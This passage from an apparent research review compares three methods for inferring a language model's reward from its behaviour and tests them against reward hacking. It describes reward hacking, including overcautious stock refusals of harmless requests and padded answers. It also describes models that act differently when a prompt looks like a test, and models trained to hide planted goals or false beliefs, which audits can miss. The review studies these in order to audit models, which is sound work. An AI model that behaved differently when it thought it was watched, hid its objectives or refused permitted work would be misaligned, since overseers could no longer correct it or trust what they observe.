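| Joselowitz and colleagues | Two Pythia models, 70 and 410 million parameters | Maximum margin: responses after training earn more than responses before it | A toxicity classifier |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Bradley–Terry, with a reward linear in fixed text features | A toxicity classifier; in a second test, a helpfulness model |
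| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B | The exact maximum-entropy form | Five existing reward models |

All three groups knew the true reward, so they could check their answers. None tested a model trying to conceal its objective.

Beigi and colleagues estimate the log ratio from samples alone, without needing either model's probabilities. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the reference model and train a network to pick out the odd one. If response i came from the trained model and the rest from the reference model, the probability of the whole set is

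π*(yᵢ|x) · Π π_ref(yⱼ|x) = (exp(r(x, yᵢ)/τ) / Z(x)) · Π π_ref(yₖ|x),

where j runs over the other responses and k over all of them. Z(x) and the last product are the same whichever response is the odd one out, so they cancel. The chance that it is response i is therefore exp(r(x, yᵢ)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all five. A network that guesses as well as possible has learned the reward, up to scale and one constant per prompt.

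With a single response from the reference model, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the odds depend exponentially on the difference in reward. Bou and colleagues present it as a model of noisy preferences. By the argument above, it is also the exact likelihood for their data if training reached its optimum and their baseline was the reference model. The margin method has no such justification. Joselowitz and colleagues set the minimum margin by hand, at 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, so the size of their inferred rewards is a poor measure of how strongly training favoured one response over another.

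### How closely the inferred rewards matched

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the reward they inferred from the larger model on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic sentences. It classified 95.2% of the toxic sentences and 74.0% of the non-toxic ones correctly, or 84.6% overall, although the paper's main text gives 88.5%. It agreed with the true reward, the classifier used to train the model, on only 72% of the sentences. The paper's figures imply that the true reward was right about 83% of the time, and two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on about 73% of sentences if their mistakes were unrelated. The method therefore seems to have learned what toxic language looks like but not the training classifier's particular errors, which someone checking a reward for flaws would most want to find.

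The design also supplied the method with a lot of information in advance. At each step, the method compared 50 toxic sentences with 50 non-toxic ones, so the observer already had to know that toxicity was the relevant attribute.

Joselowitz and colleagues also report failures that fit the log-ratio formula well. If two models behave alike, their log ratios are near zero and there is no reward to recover. When RLHF had barely changed the models, the reward inferred from the smaller one labelled every sentence non-toxic, and the reward inferred from the larger one identified only 18.4% of the toxic sentences.

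Bou and colleagues mainly measure how often the inferred reward ranks the trained model's response above the baseline's, which was 75.2% of the time for a model with one billion parameters and 77.3% for one with eight billion. These figures are hard to interpret, because even the true reward cannot score 100% when the two models often give similar responses. In the example with responses A and B, it would score 65%, counting ties as half. When used as a toxicity detector, the reward inferred from the largest model ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one 92% of the time. The equivalent figure for helpfulness was 70%.

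Their distribution over rewards narrowed sharply as they added data in five rounds. They interpret this as a reduction in ambiguity, but such a distribution also narrows when the behavioural model is wrong. The distribution covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. Their approximation also treats the feature weights as independent, which tends to make the distribution too narrow when features overlap.

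The remaining uncertainty still helped identify unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected responses from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a standard toxicity score (0.5 is chance). They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, but in a linear model both quantities increase as a text's features move away from their average, so the model's form largely guarantees a positive correlation.

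Beigi and colleagues compared inferred and true rewards directly. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across the five reward models. They claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 for all five, but only one reached that value. The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since the unknown constants affect any ranking that mixes prompts.

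### Retraining on the inferred reward

All three groups also retrained the original model with the inferred reward in place of the true one. If the inferred reward is accurate, the retrained model should behave like the audited model.

In Joselowitz and colleagues' smaller model, the original RLHF cut the probability of a toxic continuation from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training with the inferred reward cut it to 6.2%. The larger model is a weaker test because the original RLHF only reduced this probability from 23.7% to 22.2%. Training with the inferred reward reduced it to 22.3%.

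Bou and colleagues found that an inferred reward could rank text accurately and still be a poor training target. A model retrained on the reward from the first round of inference avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from the second round onwards produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. This difference would have been hard to predict from ranking accuracy, which in their comparison was 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five. The first reward ranked ordinary text well enough, but retraining pushed the model towards text that neither original model would have written, and the data had hardly constrained the reward for such text.

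Beigi and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the responses of retrained and audited models. It chose the retrained model's response 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on the same pairs without producing a separate reward, did slightly better. Simple imitation reached 38.5%.

Success in this test shows that the inferred reward describes the difference between the two models. It is weaker evidence that the audited model has an objective, since almost any behaviour fits some reward. If the audited model had learned to copy a novelist's style without any reward, an accurate log ratio would reproduce that style just as well.

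### Finding reward hacking

A reward that perfectly explains a model's behaviour does not show which parts of that behaviour are reward hacks. If a reward model overvalues long answers, those answers receive higher rewards in training, and the log ratio correctly reflects this. To identify the hacks, an observer needs other information about what the developers wanted.

Beigi and colleagues use labelled examples to identify features associated with reward hacking. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward network's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Because the reward network's last layer is linear, the reward becomes a sum of contributions from these features. They then compute each feature's average contribution on roughly 100 to 500 responses known to be hacked. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on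 these responses and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal.

This flagged 22 features for models that wrote needlessly long answers, including features for padding and repetition. It flagged 19 for overcautious models, including features for stock refusals and hedging. The table shows how well the flagged features distinguished hacked responses from others, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5.

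| Type of hacking | Score from the reward model | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an artificial reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This suggests that the features at least partly caused the unnecessary refusals.

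The method needs labelled examples of each type of hacking but, as Beigi and colleagues write, it finds the distinctive features of each type without anyone specifying them. They acknowledge that the need for labelled examples limits its use against hacking that nobody has anticipated.

### Behaviour outside the audit

All three methods assume that a model behaves the same during the audit as it does elsewhere. The log-ratio formula cannot test this assumption because it applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the trained model in the example gives ordinary users response A half the time, but returns to the reference model's probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B whenever a prompt looks like a test. Both log ratios in the audit are then zero, so the observer concludes that A and B earned the same reward, and nothing in the observed behaviour contradicts that conclusion.

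Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that language models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that this recognition makes them less likely to misbehave.

An audit can also miss an objective if its prompts don't elicit it. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives in two models, including an objective to promote a fictional dessert brand. The objectives showed up on prompts chosen to elicit them but not on harmless control prompts.

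Sampling can also miss rare responses. If training raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log ratio is 4.6, far larger than any in the example, but an observer who draws 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of not seeing it. An observer with access to both models' probabilities can calculate the log ratio for any response, including rare ones.

*Diff Mining* (2026) uses this kind of access to compare logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word. For each word, the difference between two models' logits is the log ratio, up to a constant that depends on the preceding text. *Diff Mining* tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained further to hide them. Several of the words it ranked highly matched hidden beliefs.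 For example, the names of metals matched a belief about chemical elements. This test is more relevant to concealment than the three audits are, but the method produces a list of words that somebody has to interpret, not a reward. In October 2026, *LocusRL* (2026) still listed *The Alignment Auditor* and *IR³* separately from audits of deliberately concealed goals.
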